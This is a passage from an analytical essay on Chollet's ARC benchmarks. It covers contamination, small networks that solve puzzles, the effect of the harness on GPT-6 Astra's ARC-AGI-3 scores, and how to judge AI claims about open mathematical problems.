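Chollet designed ARC to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by keeping only the largest shape or completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, objects and symmetry, and each is meant to be unlike anything on the internet.

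In a June 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet whether the largest language model a year later would score 80 per cent on the test. Chollet was "pretty skeptical", though he didn't rule it out. He said average people had scored about 85 per cent. He also said a high score alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a developer could train a model on millions of similar puzzles and so rely on overlap with the test. He would change his mind if models adapted on the spot to many truly new tasks.

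One of the best systems at the time, a small language model that Jack Cole had trained on millions of generated puzzles, scored 35 per cent. Cole also fine-tuned it separately on the examples in each test puzzle, and Chollet said that such a model would score only 1 or 2 per cent without this step. Patel replied that many believers in scaling also thought models needed some way to adapt during a task but expected it to be a fairly simple addition, and Chollet answered that this adaptation was "everything".

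Models have since scored well above 80 per cent. These are some of the scores in *Results*, published by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
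| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. In December 2025, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. A system that repeatedly checked and revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers reached 54 per cent.

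### Reasoning "tied to model knowledge"

Whether these scores meet Chollet's condition depends on how new the puzzles were to the models. In its review of that year's results, ARC Prize (2025) argued that the reasoning of current models was "tied to model knowledge". On this view, a reasoning model can reliably learn a kind of task if its training covered the general subject and there is a way to check its answers. It can adapt to problems that differ somewhat from its training examples, but only within subjects its training covered.

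ARC Prize gives models each puzzle grid as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or saying that the digits stand for colours. While working on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material, but couldn't tell whether Google had added it deliberately or how much it had helped the model.

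ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, so the model was probably not recalling their answers. But the private puzzles resemble the public ones, so a subtler form of contamination is possible. A model trained on enough public puzzles could learn the kinds of rules the designers tend to use. It would still be learning, perhaps even learning rules, but the test would no longer measure how it handles unfamiliar problems.

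The review contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is "not bound to knowledge". That goes too far, since a person who has never studied algebra can't reason well about it either. People and models probably differ mainly in how much material they need before they can reason about a subject.

### Networks that had read nothing

The same review describes two tiny networks that solved some ARC puzzles without pretraining on text. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It starts with a rough answer, updates an internal record of its work several times, and uses that record to revise the answer. It repeats the updates and revision up to 16 times.

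Isaac Liao's CompressARC is a more extreme case, with 76,000 parameters and no training data except the puzzle it is solving. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters, trains for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and gives one answer. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

It works by looking for a short description of the puzzle. A cell with ten possible colours takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to specify, so listing three output grids of 100 cells each takes about 1,000 bits. A rule such as "reflect the input from left to right" can produce all three grids and takes far fewer bits to state. Training penalises both a complicated network and the information needed to correct its errors, which favours a rule over a list, as regularisation did in the modular-addition network. The network can then apply the rule to the test grid.

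CompressARC had no earlier training, so it can't have retrieved a memorized solution. Its success undermines the idea that solving these puzzles requires a large store of patterns, though it doesn't show how language models solve them. By Chollet's estimate, the language models of 2024 stored vastly more knowledge but solved far fewer puzzles unless they were trained further on the test examples. This supports his view that they lacked a way to learn during the task. However, CompressARC failed on four puzzles in five, and because it starts afresh on each one, it doesn't improve with practice.

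### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 partly to reduce overlap with earlier puzzles. A model sees a simple game without instructions. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and finish several levels. Its score depends on how far it gets and how few actions it needs. At least two people solved each of the 135 games without special training.

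At first, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 per cent. The models often noticed what a single action did but couldn't combine these observations to understand the game. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 thought one game might be Breakout, with bricks and a paddle, when it involved combinations of keys. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game with a wrong theory about its rules, then kept the theory and got stuck on the next level.

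These are the mistakes to expect from template filling. If the evidence had ended there, it would have supported Chollet's account well.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026 the model had scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. Of the two harnesses, the Standard one is the same for every developer and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long records instead of discarding them.

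| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI had argued for this kind of change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up to compare models fairly.

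A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that removes this memory partly measures how well a model takes notes. But scores show how much models have improved only if the harness stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8, which TNW had itself published. On the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7. The November scores near 100 may come from the Provider Adapter, so they don't show how much models have improved on the Standard harness since then.

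Astra's way of playing is at least as informative as its score. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models began to solve the games. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to a compact set of rules and planned moves, using a shorthand it invented as it played. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote new programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path and others for combat and the guards' movements, and checked their predictions against what happened.

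This is very close to the on-the-spot program building that Chollet said language models were poor at. Astra's programs used familiar parts, such as methods for searching a maze, but Chollet's definition allows for that.

### Has a model met Chollet's condition?

The games had new rules, and Astra learned them quickly from experience, which fits much of what he asked for. But the games may have resembled others in its training data. Some ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra had practised on hundreds of similar games. The objection ARC Prize raised about the grid puzzles could therefore apply here too. Such practice would help explain why Astra learned so quickly, but Astra would still have had to find the particular rules of each new game.

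ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Chollet reviewed that assessment before publication but may not have agreed with all of it. In December 2024, he had proposed a different test, under which AI reaches general intelligence when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is already looking for a successor to ARC-AGI-3.

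The result also doesn't show that more pretraining text was responsible, since *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Chollet seems to have been right that models needed a way to adapt during a task, but developers seem to have been able to add one to a language model, as the optimists expected.

Success on unfamiliar games also doesn't guarantee reliability on everyday tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained of repeated steps and odd questions during long tasks. The model scored the same as its predecessor on a test of programming agents. It scored 62 on a broad index of abilities, three points below Claude Fable 5.2, which had done slightly worse on ARC-AGI-3. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #197*, likewise found Astra more intelligent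 but less useful in many ways. User complaints are weak evidence, but the index scores also suggest that solving unfamiliar problems and doing everyday work are partly separate abilities.

### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem avoids one weakness of ARC, because its solution can't be in the training data if nobody has found one. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture says that if a network stays in one piece when any single line is removed, it has a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the edges of the six faces form six loops, and each edge belongs to two faces. The conjecture is hard to prove for networks that can't be drawn on a flat surface without crossings, because they have no faces to supply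 the loops.

A correct proof of such a conjecture rules out copying the whole answer, provided nobody had already solved it. It is also better evidence than a high score on a difficult exam such as FrontierMath, where the examiners already know the answers. But a problem listed as open may have been solved in an old paper under another name, or its solution may follow easily from a result in a neighbouring field.

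The proof also has to be correct. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. This can rule out gaps in the reasoning, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Lean will accept a valid proof of an easier statement, for example if a definition leaves out the hard cases. In November 2026, Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentioned a claimed Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Zvi hadn't yet examined the proof. A claim of this importance should carry little weight until specialists have checked both the proof and the statement it proves.

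Even a correct and important theorem doesn't show how different its method is from known ones. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and each step can use any of 50 standard techniques. That gives nearly 10^17 possible sequences, so a model could find a proof that nobody had written before using only standard techniques. Such a proof would be like the unfamiliar routes made of familiar roads in Nadgir's experiments. If a computer can check proofs, a company can also run a model thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works.

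Mathematicians have no agreed way to measure how different two methods are, and judging this requires a thorough knowledge of earlier work. Zvi reported in December 2026 that an OpenAI mathematics paper might have developed new theory as well as solving an existing problem. This was in doubt because people disagreed about which earlier work the paper should have cited. The paper is evidence of skilful recombination if that work already contained the main idea, but otherwise it comes closer to showing that a model can contribute an idea of its own.

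Researchers could learn more by choosing a list of open problems in advance, giving a model the same budget for each and publishing both failures and successes. A model that solves one problem in a hundred can look as impressive in a company's announcements as one that solves most of them. A fixed list would give a success rate, though not a measure of originality. To test whether a model depended on a particular earlier idea, researchers could remove the papers containing it from the training text and train the model again, as Kandpal's team did for trivia. Retraining a leading model would be extremely expensive.

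It would also be a mistake to exclude methods that build on known ones. Human mathematicians prove most of their theorems by combining existing techniques, so that standard would exclude those theorems too.
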